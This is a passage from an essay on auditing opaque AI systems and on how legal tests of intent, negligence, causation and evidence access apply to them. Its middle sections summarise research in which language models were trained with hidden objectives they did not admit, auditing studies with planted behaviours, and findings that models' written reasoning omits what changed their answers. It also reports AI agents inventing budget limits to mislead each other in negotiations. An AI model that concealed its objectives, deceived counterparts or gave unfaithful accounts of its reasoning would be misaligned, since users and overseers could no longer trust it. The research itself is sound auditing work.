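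These methods also disagree in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six of them, including LIME and a version of Shapley values, on tables, text and images. The methods often differed on which features mattered most and in which direction, and the data scientists interviewed for the study had no principled way of choosing among them. Methods can disagree even when nobody has miscalculated. In the triage example, −0.43, −0.345 and −0.49 are all correct answers to slightly different questions about the same four scores. Opposing experts in court could therefore each honestly report a different main cause.

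There is a worse problem than disagreement. Imagine three classifiers that look only at the pulse, and a population in which pulses of 70, 78 and 86 are equally common:

| Pulse | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 78 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 86 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The average score is 0.31 in all three models. A patient with a pulse of 78 also scores 0.31, so his pulse has a Shapley value of zero in each model when measured against that average. These values are exact, but they don't help an auditor tell the models apart. A faster pulse would have kept him in hospital under model B, and a slower one would have done so under model C, but neither would have under model A.

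Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers any method with two properties. Its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each. If the possible models are moderately varied, as neural networks are, such a method can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether raising a feature would raise the output. Shapley values have both properties. So does integrated gradients, a popular method that uses the model's internal gradients, so white-box access alone does not avoid the problem. The theorem limits what an attribution can guarantee across all those models, but a Shapley value may still be informative about a particular one. Bilodeau and colleagues advise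 deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model about exactly that, which here would take two queries, at 70 and at 86.

A query of this kind is the auditor's best way to trace a decision to its inputs, and it is quite a good one. However, it only shows how the classifier behaves, so the auditor can learn that "chest pain" would have raised the patient's score to 0.80 but not how ill he was.

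### Opening the model

White-box access lets an auditor compute gradients directly. Without it, an auditor who wants to estimate how each of the digit reader's 784 pixels affects an output has to change them one at a time and compare each result with the original, which takes 785 queries for a single image. With the parameters, the auditor can compute all 784 gradient values in one backward pass. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box searches for failures as inefficient versions of white-box ones. Grey-box access lies in between, since an auditor who sees even a probability instead of only a yes or no can tell whether a change moved the output in the right direction.

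White-box access can also give evidence that a model lacks a behavior. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter its users' politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect examples of the model's answers. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal values whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics. But a classifier that could tell would not prove that the model does adapt them, because a network may represent a fact without using it.

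Vendors worry that a model will leak if auditors can inspect its internals. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, or run their programs on the model through an interface that doesn't release its parameters. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how much access helps auditors. The researchers planted an objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. They first trained it on text that included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that grade a language model's answers during training). Then they trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and not to admit why. Four teams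 that knew none of this looked for the objective. The three teams that could inspect the parameters and search the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

The successful teams attacked the model with unusual prompts, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's values into many components that often match recognisable concepts. Access to the parameters may not explain their success, because every team that had the parameters also had the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) states that earlier success at this task relied crucially on the training data.

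Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents instead of human teams and with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first turns a layer's values into a short English description, and the second turns the description back into values. Training rewards the pair for closely reproducing the original values. Agents with this tool could find the root cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Agents that could search only the first-stage training text, which contained the invented study, also did well, and the new tool did not improve their results. Agents with all of the training data did worse than agents with only the first-stage text, because they mostly searched the later stages.

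The same tool has helped diagnose a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Reading a network's internals can therefore sometimes help trace a fault to its training data, as attribution methods try to do, but from a vaguer starting point.

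The largest comparison of tools, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit from white-box methods. It planted 14 behaviours in 56 language models and gave an AI investigator one additional tool at a time. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools used only queries, with a helper model writing many varied prompts, and reached between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. On one of the easier groups of models, tools that read or alter the internals raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Some tools lowered the success rate because the investigator followed false leads.

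That doesn't quite refute Casper and colleagues, since an auditor who has the parameters can still send queries. Also, two of the three winning tools let the auditor write the opening of the model's reply or have the model continue raw text, and a vendor's ordinary interface may allow neither.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to put three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into small language models, keeping the strength of each quirk about equal. The tools' success in recovering a quirk depended heavily on the training method. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training, often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar effect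 of training method in two sets of models released by other researchers.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviours that models show on real users' prompts, rather than planted faults, and looked for the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, a model misstated what a small computer function returns in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. They also tested three tools that read a model's internal values, including natural language autoencoders, and found that none helped an AI predictor judge which edits would change a behaviour. This held across two target models and three families of predictor. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that the feature caused the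 behaviour in only 0.6 percent of the cases where it did.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model could simply run the edit. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars. Like Bilodeau and colleagues, they favour direct experiments over general-purpose explanations. I see no good reason for an auditor to do otherwise when she can run one.

Better tools may not change this soon. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved the training of these autoencoders, which reduced false claims and produced better results on most of their tests. One exception was the test closest to a lawsuit, which involves determining whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's internal values may carry little information about what it would have done in other circumstances.

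Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the method itself. Training rewards a description if the second model can rebuild the original values from it, and a description can identify the values well enough for that while being wrong about what they do. They prefer evidence from intervention. In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Such experiments take a lot of work for each prompt. Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator who has read that a tool reveals a model's "true thoughts" will treat its output as testimony. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that the descriptions contain false claims, and they check their findings by other methods.

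### A model's written reasons

Suppose the hospital had used a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the log contained "normal pulse, no chest pain, probably dental". This looks like a doctor's note, and a court might read it as one.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, pushed models towards wrong answers either by making option A the right answer to every worked example in the prompt or by having the user suggest an answer. The suggestions lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The models' written reasoning argued for the wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned these influences. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints into questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7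 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

Those models are old now, but Karvonen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in newer ones on ordinary prompts. They also found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even when the reasoning was visible.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. If the log had read "patient is uninsured, send home", that would have been serious evidence, and the auditor could have tested it by changing the insurance field and running the record again. A log with no mention of insurance is much weaker evidence, and it doesn't prove that insurance played no part.

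Training may help models report more accurately on their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved substantially, including on kinds of prompts not used in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

### A fault found without reading the network

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is one of the most consequential audits of a medical algorithm. It examined a commercial risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional nursing help and appointments. The algorithm had no hidden layers and did not use race. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those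 above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, inputs and later outcomes of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They compared patients with the same score by counting their active chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. They calculated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

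The researchers found that the disparity arose because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care over the coming year. It predicted cost about equally well for both races. But Black patients cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how sick Black patients are.

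To check this, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent.

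This is a complete trace to a design choice, and it would have worked as well on a deep network because no step depended on the type of model. It did require outside-the-box access, since the auditor needed to be told the target and given health records that measured illness separately from spending. An auditor limited to queries could have submitted any number of patients of both races and found nothing, because race was not an input.

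The triage classifier might have a similar fault. Suppose the vendor labelled past patients "urgent" only if the hospital had admitted them. Then every man with jaw pain whom a doctor had wrongly sent home would appear in the training data as a correct example of a patient who could go home. The auditor would learn this from one line of documentation or from the person who prepared the labels.

### The case for models that people can read

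Cynthia Rudin thinks auditors should not have to do most of this work. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful fields, such as those in a patient's record. Her example is a rule that is about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret risk score. The rule predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences.

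Her more general argument is that when many models do about equally well (predictive multiplicity), there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to read.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A rule-based model learned from the records that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well, but a hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home. The neural network was the most accurate model in the project, but the researchers decided against using it because it had probably learned the same pattern and perhaps others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that was nearly as accurate as the best black-box methods, and in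 which a doctor could find the asthma effect and remove it.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful fields and weaker for photographs, scans and free text, where deep networks have made their largest gains. She points to image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but these are only partly readable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London notes that doctors have long prescribed effective drugs before anyone knew how they worked, and argues that careful testing of accuracy matters more than an explanation.

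People may also make poor use of a readable model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found, in experiments on predicting apartment prices, that participants who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Koh and Liang's hospital model also had no hidden layers, but its coefficients did not show that its training data included almost no children. A short formula for predicting cost would have treated Black patients just as badly as the commercial score did.

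Still, the triage classifier is the sort of system Rudin has in mind, because it uses a few meaningful fields and its decisions can lead to a patient's death. She proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where a readable model performs equally well. An auditor with the training data could check for such a model in the man's case by fitting a short scoring rule to the same records and comparing its errors with the network's. If the rule did as well, the vendor would have to explain why it sold the hospital a model that nobody could read.

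## Where do the legal tests of intent, negligence and causation fail?

If the man with jaw pain sues, his lawyer has to use an auditor's findings to establish what the defendant intended, what they should have foreseen, and what harm their conduct caused. Courts developed these questions for judging people, and *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argued that black-box models often make them unanswerable. Courts normally answer them by cross-examining people, reading their emails and drawing on common experience of why people act as they do. Nobody can cross-examine a neural network, and if its developers could not predict what it would do, their emails may reveal little about the decision at issue.

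According to Bathaee, how badly the tests fail depends on how opaque the model is. If the model is a strong black box, nobody can determine, even through later experiments, how it reached an output, which information decided it, or how its inputs rank in importance. Experiments on a weak black box can produce a rough ranking of the inputs. Bathaee calls both categories idealisations.

The triage classifier is a weak black box, and an expert can do more with it than rank its inputs by importance. Bathaee points out that a ranking would not settle an individual case, because an input that usually matters little can be decisive for one person. But re-running the man's record with "chest pain" added shows whether its absence was decisive for him. An expert can do this with any model that still runs, so strong black boxes should be rare. The most common way to create one may be to overwrite a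 model with an update and keep no copy of the old version.

### Three tests of intent

Some laws apply only if the defendant intended a forbidden result. Bathaee calls this effect intent. He imagines a network that trades shares. It has access to prices, news and a Twitter account, and its only instruction is to make a profit. It learns to repost news articles around the time of its trades, and to place orders that it quickly withdraws. A share price collapses, the network profits, and investors sue for market manipulation. One American test requires a "purpose or conscious object" of moving prices, but the designer only asked for profit and doesn't know what part the reposts play in the strategy.

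Bathaee contrasts this with the real case of a trader named Coscia, who was convicted of spoofing, or placing orders to mislead other traders while planning to cancel them. The programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy". If a model learns its strategy in training, the trader may never have described that strategy to a programmer.

Basis intent concerns the reasons behind an action or opinion. In Bathaee's example, a bank uses a network to appraise the houses that back its mortgage investments, and an investor claims that the appraisals were wrong. American securities law treats an appraisal as an opinion, so the investor must show either that the bank did not believe the appraisals or that it misleadingly left out facts about how it reached them. If the investor alleges that the network ignored floor area, the bank can reply that the network received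 the floor area of every house. Bathaee concludes that nobody could prove the network gave floor area too little weight.

That goes too far, since an expert with access could change the floor area and see how the appraisal changes. The bigger obstacle for the investor is that a court may dismiss the case before any expert gets access. Even if the experiment showed that the appraisals were bad, it would not show that the bank disbelieved them.

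A second example comes from antitrust law, where a dominant firm may have to show a legitimate business reason for conduct that hurts a rival. A software company's network removes slow features from a product, including one that a competitor depends on. The network may have removed that feature to improve performance, or because the company had given it profit figures and hurting the competitor was most profitable. Bathaee says that examining the network afterwards could not verify either reason. But its instructions and training data might, and the company may have records of these design choices.

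Gatekeeping intent is intent that a claimant must show before a court will consider the rest of the claim. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a neutral law that burdens one race more than another is unconstitutional only if there is evidence of discriminatory intent. Bathaee imagines a judge who relies on a model trained on racially biased past sentencing decisions. The model reproduces the bias through the defendants' zip codes, although the judge did not intend to discriminate and the model cannot form intent.

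The main obstacle here is proving intent, not opacity. Even if an expert proved that a defendant's zip code had added two years to his sentence, the defendant would have shown a biased effect but would still have no evidence that the judge intended it. Bathaee notes that courts already dismiss many such claims against human officials for lack of proof of intent. The black box makes matters worse mainly because a case that ends early never reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

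### What must someone have foreseen?

The man's claim against the triage vendor would be for negligence, since nobody thinks the vendor intended his heart attack. The difficulty is what Bathaee calls conduct-regulating causation, the rules that limit liability to results a careful person could have guarded against. The best known of these rules is proximate cause, which makes defendants liable only for reasonably foreseeable harm. Bathaee cites automated trading programs that set off sudden market crashes, which were hard to predict even though people had written the programs' rules. He argues that if the creator of a learned model cannot foresee its effects, a reasonable person cannot either, and the claim fails.

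Whether it does fail depends on how precisely someone must have foreseen the error:

| What must have been foreseeable | In the triage case | Would the man's claim pass? |
|---|---|---|
| This exact error | A man of 52 with jaw and back pain and a normal pulse scores 0.31 | No |
| This type of error | The classifier misses heart trouble in patients without chest pain | Probably |
| Some error | The classifier sends some seriously ill patients home | Yes |

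According to a standard textbook that Bathaee quotes in a footnote, a negligent defendant must have been able to foresee "the kind of harm" that occurred. If the law required people to foresee the exact error, the man would lose, but so would almost everyone who sues for negligence. A driver who speeds past a school cannot know which child will step into the road. Bathaee's argument that negligence fails is strongest if the exact error must be foreseeable, and the textbook he cites does not support that reading.

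It is more reasonable to require only that the type of error was foreseeable, and the man could probably show that it was. Doctors know that pain in the jaw or back can signal heart trouble, so a careful vendor would have thought to test for it. But this requirement would defeat some other negligence claims. Suppose the classifier instead gave low scores to patients whose blood pressure reading ended in zero, because one hospital in the training data had rounded its readings and had mostly treated mild cases. Nobody would think to test for that, and because the model is opaque, the vendor could not have found it by reading the parameters.

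Whether the error was foreseeable then depends largely on how the court describes it. For the same patient, the court could say that the system marked down patients with round readings, which was unforeseeable, or that it missed a heart attack, which was foreseeable.

If it is enough to foresee that the classifier will make some errors, every vendor meets the test. A vendor whose classifier wrongly clears one patient in 1,000 can predict that a hospital with 20,000 arrivals a year will send home about 20 people who should have stayed, without being able to name any of them. Bathaee recommends something close to this for black-box models that act without human supervision. He would ask whether the harm was a foreseeable consequence of using such a model at all, and he calls this a question of "conceivability, not foreseeability". (It belongs to a wider proposal in which liability becomes easier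 to establish as transparency and supervision decrease.)

However, a careful vendor can predict those 20 patients just as well as a careless one, so foreseeability no longer separates the two and the case depends entirely on which precautions were reasonable. The claimant again has to name a specific precaution that a court can assess, such as testing the classifier on heart patients without chest pain, because a court can do little with the complaint that the vendor should have tested more.

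### From carelessness to score, and from score to harm

The man must also prove causation, which involves two links. One link, from the score to his injury, can be settled without explaining the network. The hospital's log and the cut-off show why the nurse sent him home, and a heart specialist can testify about what treatment would have achieved that night, though the hospital may dispute the medical evidence.

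The other link runs from somebody's carelessness to the score. Suppose the man proves that the vendor never tested the classifier on heart patients without chest pain. He still has to show that the test would have revealed the fault, that the vendor would then have corrected it, and that the corrected classifier would have kept him in hospital. Say that the chances of these are 90, 80 and 60 percent, each assuming the one before. The chance that all three hold is

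$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.432$$

Many courts require a probability above 50 percent, which each step meets but the whole chain does not. Even if the court doesn't multiply the probabilities, the vendor's expert will. The man's expert could try to raise the last probability by retraining the classifier with more records of heart patients without chest pain, using several random seeds, and counting how many versions keep him in hospital. That would require the vendor's data and a lot of money.

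This difficulty applies mainly to carelessness before or during training. If a reasonable vendor would have set the cut-off at 0.3, the man's score of 0.31 would have kept him in hospital, and he can prove this by comparing the two numbers. If a reasonable hospital would have had a doctor see every patient with unexplained jaw pain, he only has to show what the doctor would have done. He doesn't need to explain why the network produced 0.31 in either case, so a claimant's lawyer should look first for mistakes in how people used the score.

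Bathaee uses the term "conduct-nexus causation" for rules that require a minimum connection between the unlawful conduct and the injury. One such rule is reliance, which a fraud plaintiff usually has to prove. In his example, an investment firm's network buys shares in a company that has lied about a research project. The firm must show that the lie affected the purchase. If it kept a copy of the network, an expert can remove the false information from the inputs and see whether the network would still have bought the shares. If it kept no copy, the claim will probably fail. Bathaee observes that shifting the burden of proof to the lying company would not solve the problem, since the company can't examine the missing network either.

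Bathaee's other example concerns standing, the right to bring a case. In American federal courts, the injury must be "fairly traceable" to the conduct that the claimant challenges. In his example, a government agency uses a strong black box to allocate drilling rights, an oil company drills, and a neighbour's land is damaged. Bathaee thinks the neighbour might fail to establish standing because nobody can explain the allocation. This seems doubtful, because the neighbour has to connect the damage to the drilling and the drilling to the agency's decision, and neither connection depends on why the network picked that plot. The network's reasons would matter later, if the neighbour argued that the agency had weighed the wrong things.

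### Is control lost or only spread out?

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, objects to describing AI systems as autonomous, unpredictable and unexplainable. A trained network carries out a fixed calculation, and people chose the model design, data and training procedure behind it. On this view, people still have control over the result, but it is spread among so many of them that it is hard to say whose choice mattered. Courts have faced that problem before. For example, if a brick falls on a pedestrian, the causes may include gravity, a flaw in the building, the pedestrian's route, and someone who wanted to drop it.

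Courts have several ways of handling uncertainty about whether carelessness caused a score. Where the law allows proportional liability, the defendant pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the loss. In the calculation above, the man would receive 43.2 percent of his damages instead of nothing. Kim also mentions enterprise liability, under which a victim who shows that an enterprise's activity was flawed need not identify the exact cause within it. Legislators can go further and require courts to presume the causal link once the claimant has proved fault.

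The usual "but for" test, which counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, can also fail when control is spread across several firms. Suppose the data supplier mislabelled some records and the vendor carelessly discarded others. The man scored 0.31 with both mistakes, but would have scored 0.42 with either one alone and 0.65 with neither. Correcting one mistake would still have left him below 0.5, so under the "but for" test neither mistake caused him to score below 0.5, although he would have stayed in hospital if both firms had been careful. Some legal theorists avoid this result by counting a mistake as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient to produce the outcome. According to Kim, courts have rarely applied this criterion.

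Kim is right that a claimant can win without a full explanation of the network. But the fixed calculation supports Kim's argument less than it seems to, because even a full replay of training may not show which choice led to the 0.31. Proportional liability needs a probability, and without retraining experiments that probability may be a guess. Kim also leaves open what "reasonable foreseeability" should mean for AI, so the blood-pressure example remains a problem. The article deals with tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, and doesn't offer a fix for the intent tests.

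### Intent as something courts assign

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts infer intent from conduct, or assign it, to decide who should bear the consequences. In their view, legal intent was never a description of what someone was actually thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he was joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or combining what several employees knew. A court could similarly attribute an AI system's conduct to the company that deployed it, without deciding whether the system has intentions of its own.

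Gervais and Nay add experiments meant to show what such companies can now be expected to know. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, AI agents consistently misled each other, for example by inventing budget limits, although nobody had told them to. The evidence is thin because, by their own account, an AI programming tool, Claude Code, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with minimal human steering. Still, a company that has seen its own system behave like this can hardly claim surprise when it does so again.

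This helps with effect intent where the law accepts recklessness (consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk) or wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding knowledge of something one believes is probably true). The designer of the trading network might be liable if he noticed it placing and cancelling orders and chose not to look into it. Bathaee agrees that wilful blindness can apply to a trader in that position. But where the law requires a conscious aim to move prices, awareness of a risk is not enough, and the test still fails.

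For basis intent, Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against a defendant for deploying a system whose behaviour it cannot reconstruct. This would stop the bank from avoiding liability because its network is opaque. It might also penalise a bank that believed its appraisals and had tested them thoroughly, simply for using a network.

The argument is least helpful to the prisoner with the biased sentence. In *Washington v. Davis*, the Supreme Court held that a racially unequal effect is not enough to prove intent, so a court that inferred intent only from the model's pattern of sentences would depart from that decision.

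### People are opaque too

Another reply to Bathaee starts from his own comparison of neural networks with the human brain. If a doctor had sent the man home, a court would have asked whether a competent doctor would have done the same, not which of her neurons fired or which lecture had taught her to discount jaw pain. Even an honest doctor may not know exactly why a patient struck her as healthy. Since courts judge doctors without tracing their decisions, it seems unfair to demand a trace from a machine.

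Negligence has never depended on access to anyone's inner workings. Reliance is even easier to test in a neural network than in a person. A fund manager who bought shares after reading a false statement can only guess what she would have done without it, but an expert can rerun a saved network with the statement removed.

It is less convincing for basis intent. A court can ask the fund manager for her reasons, compare them with her emails, and watch her under cross-examination. She may be mistaken or lying, but judges and jurors have long experience of people doing both. They have no such experience with neural networks, and the experiments on written reasoning by Turpin, Chen and their colleagues show how easily a model's stated reasons can omit what changed its answer.

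A doctor owes her patients a duty of care, so a court that finds she fell below the standard has identified a wrongdoer, and her employer may have to pay damages. A classifier owes no such duty, even if its workings are fully transparent, so a court that finds its score worse than any competent doctor's judgement must still find a person or company whose carelessness led to it.

### Harm without a wrongdoer

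Gervais and Nay credit Andreas Matthias with introducing the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases in which a machine's actions cannot be traced directly to a human intention. The lack of intention alone need not defeat a negligence claim, since careless people rarely intend the harm they cause. A more troubling possibility is that a machine causes harm that cannot be traced to any wrongful act, careless or deliberate.

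Suppose the data supplier checked its labels, and the vendor tested the classifier on heart patients without chest pain and found that it did as well as doctors. Suppose also that the hospital trained its nurses and reviewed the results every month. The man still scores 0.31, perhaps because of the random seed. Greater care by everyone involved would not have helped him.

This matters for corrective justice, the principle that someone who wrongfully injures another person owes that person repair, which many theorists regard as the foundation of tort law. If the vendor was careless but the man can't prove it, he is owed repair and lacks only evidence, which better records or a presumption in his favour might make up for. If nobody was careless, more evidence won't give him a claim, and a presumption of fault would make an innocent party pay.

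Proportional liability fits awkwardly with corrective justice. The vendor's carelessness either injured the man or it did not, and paying 43.2 percent of his damages is not the right repair in either case. Kim cites the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who observed in 1987 that courts were deciding some cases for claimants who could not prove causation. A legislature may have good reasons to compensate these people, such as spreading losses or making those who profit from a risk pay for it, but those reasons do not come from corrective justice.

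Bathaee tries to find a wrong in these cases by asking whether anyone should have used the black box at all. This works if the classifier was untested or a readable model would have done as well, but not if the classifier was the best tool available and the hospital had good grounds for using it.

The law has always left some blameless accidents uncompensated, including the reasonable mistakes of competent doctors. The classifier changes which mistakes fall into this group. If a doctor had sent the man home, he could have claimed compensation, because a careful doctor would have kept him. When a carefully built and carefully used classifier makes the same mistake, he may have no claim against anyone.

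## What evidence can an affected person obtain?

The man with jaw pain has his discharge papers and his memory of that evening. The hospital has the log with his score of 0.31, and the vendor has the classifier, its test results and any emails about the cut-off. In an American federal case, he would try to get these through discovery, which covers material relevant to a claim and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court weighs the cost of producing the material and how much access each side already has, among other things. If he sues only the hospital, the vendor has stronger protection against orders to disclose because it is not a party to the case.

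Cen and colleagues studied how requests like his have fared in 13 cases or groups of cases, on matters from DNA evidence to visa applications. They started with cases they knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports, then followed citations to and from those cases and searched legal databases with AI tools. They could not draw a random sample because many disputes over access end in minor court orders that are hard to find. Their collection therefore shows which arguments companies use, but not how often those arguments win.

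### Why requests fail

A company may argue that the claimant doesn't need the material because a general description of its method is enough, its own studies already prove the system works, or the system only advised the person who decided. Canada's immigration department made the last argument about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays visa applications for officers and offers them ready-made reasons for refusal. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the court accepted that Chinook does not make decisions, and so saw no need for the applicants to have the spreadsheets their officer had used. The department no longer had those spreadsheets because it deleted them daily.

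Other arguments against disclosure are that it would reveal trade secrets, compromise users' privacy or involve too much data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about the training of Meta's language models, the judge refused to order production of the raw data behind one stage of training. He relied on a technical paper in which Meta had called that data "massive". Meta had written the passage to explain why it used only a small, high-quality part of the data, not to estimate how much work it would take to hand the data over.

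A company may also offer access on its own terms. When the *New York Times* and other newspapers sued OpenAI, it let them search its training data on two virtual machines it controlled. After the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed how the newspapers had used the machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the results were no longer reliable.

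Together, the two kinds of argument require the claimant to justify access with evidence he can get only through access. Suppose the man asks for the vendor's test results on heart patients without chest pain. The vendor replies that the results are secret and that the man has given no reason to think the classifier does badly on such patients. Any such reason would be in the results. Cen and colleagues use the term "privatization of proof" for this situation, in which a private party controls the evidence and can demand a justification for access to it.

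Challengers usually lack seven things: the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. The parties mostly fight over the first four, but the last three determine whether a claimant can use what the court orders disclosed. In Houston, teachers sued over software that scored them by their students' test results. Their expert saw part of the source code but could not reproduce a single score, because each one depended on the data of every other teacher. In Michigan, people sued over a system that had wrongly accused them of unemployment fraud, and the court excluded their expert because their lawyers had not followed the disclosure rules. The most damaging figure about that system came from a review that no individual claimant could have done, in which the state's auditor examined more than 22,000 fraud findings and concluded that 93 percent did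 not involve fraud.

### The TrueAllele cases

The program TrueAllele interprets DNA samples too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the same data if an unrelated person did instead. Its maker, Cybergenetics, treats the source code as a trade secret. Defendants have repeatedly asked for the code so they could challenge the results.

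In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court overturned an order to disclose the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program. The court reasoned that the defence already understood the method from patents and articles, and that published studies were enough to assess its reliability. Much of the evidence for this came from Mark Perlin, who had developed TrueAllele, had a financial interest in it, and testified for the prosecution.

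In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), by contrast, the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code to the defense. Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting, and TrueAllele connected him to a revolver and a ski mask. Cybergenetics had offered to let his expert read the code, but not run the program, under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic fine of one million dollars for any breach. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years.

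The judges held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the code is entitled to it under a protective order, which limits who may see it and what they may do with it. To assess that need, a trial judge should consider how specific the request is, whether expert evidence supports it, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything else particular to the case. Pickett met this test. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that the prosecution relied on, and the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every validation study.

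The court also had an example of what a code review can find. New York City's medical examiner had developed a similar program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and a federal judge had ordered disclosure of its code. Nathaniel Adams, who later became Pickett's expert, read it and found that FST did not use the method described in its validation studies. It left out some DNA locations that its developers considered weakly informative, which nobody could have learned from the documentation. Such programs multiply together the ratios from separate locations, so leaving one out can greatly change the result. If three locations give 20, 10 and 0.5, the total is 100. Without the third, which points away from the suspect, the total is 200. Experts who submitted a brief in Pickett's case said the hidden step in FST tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. By then prosecutors had used FST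 in thousands of cases, and the medical examiner phased it out.

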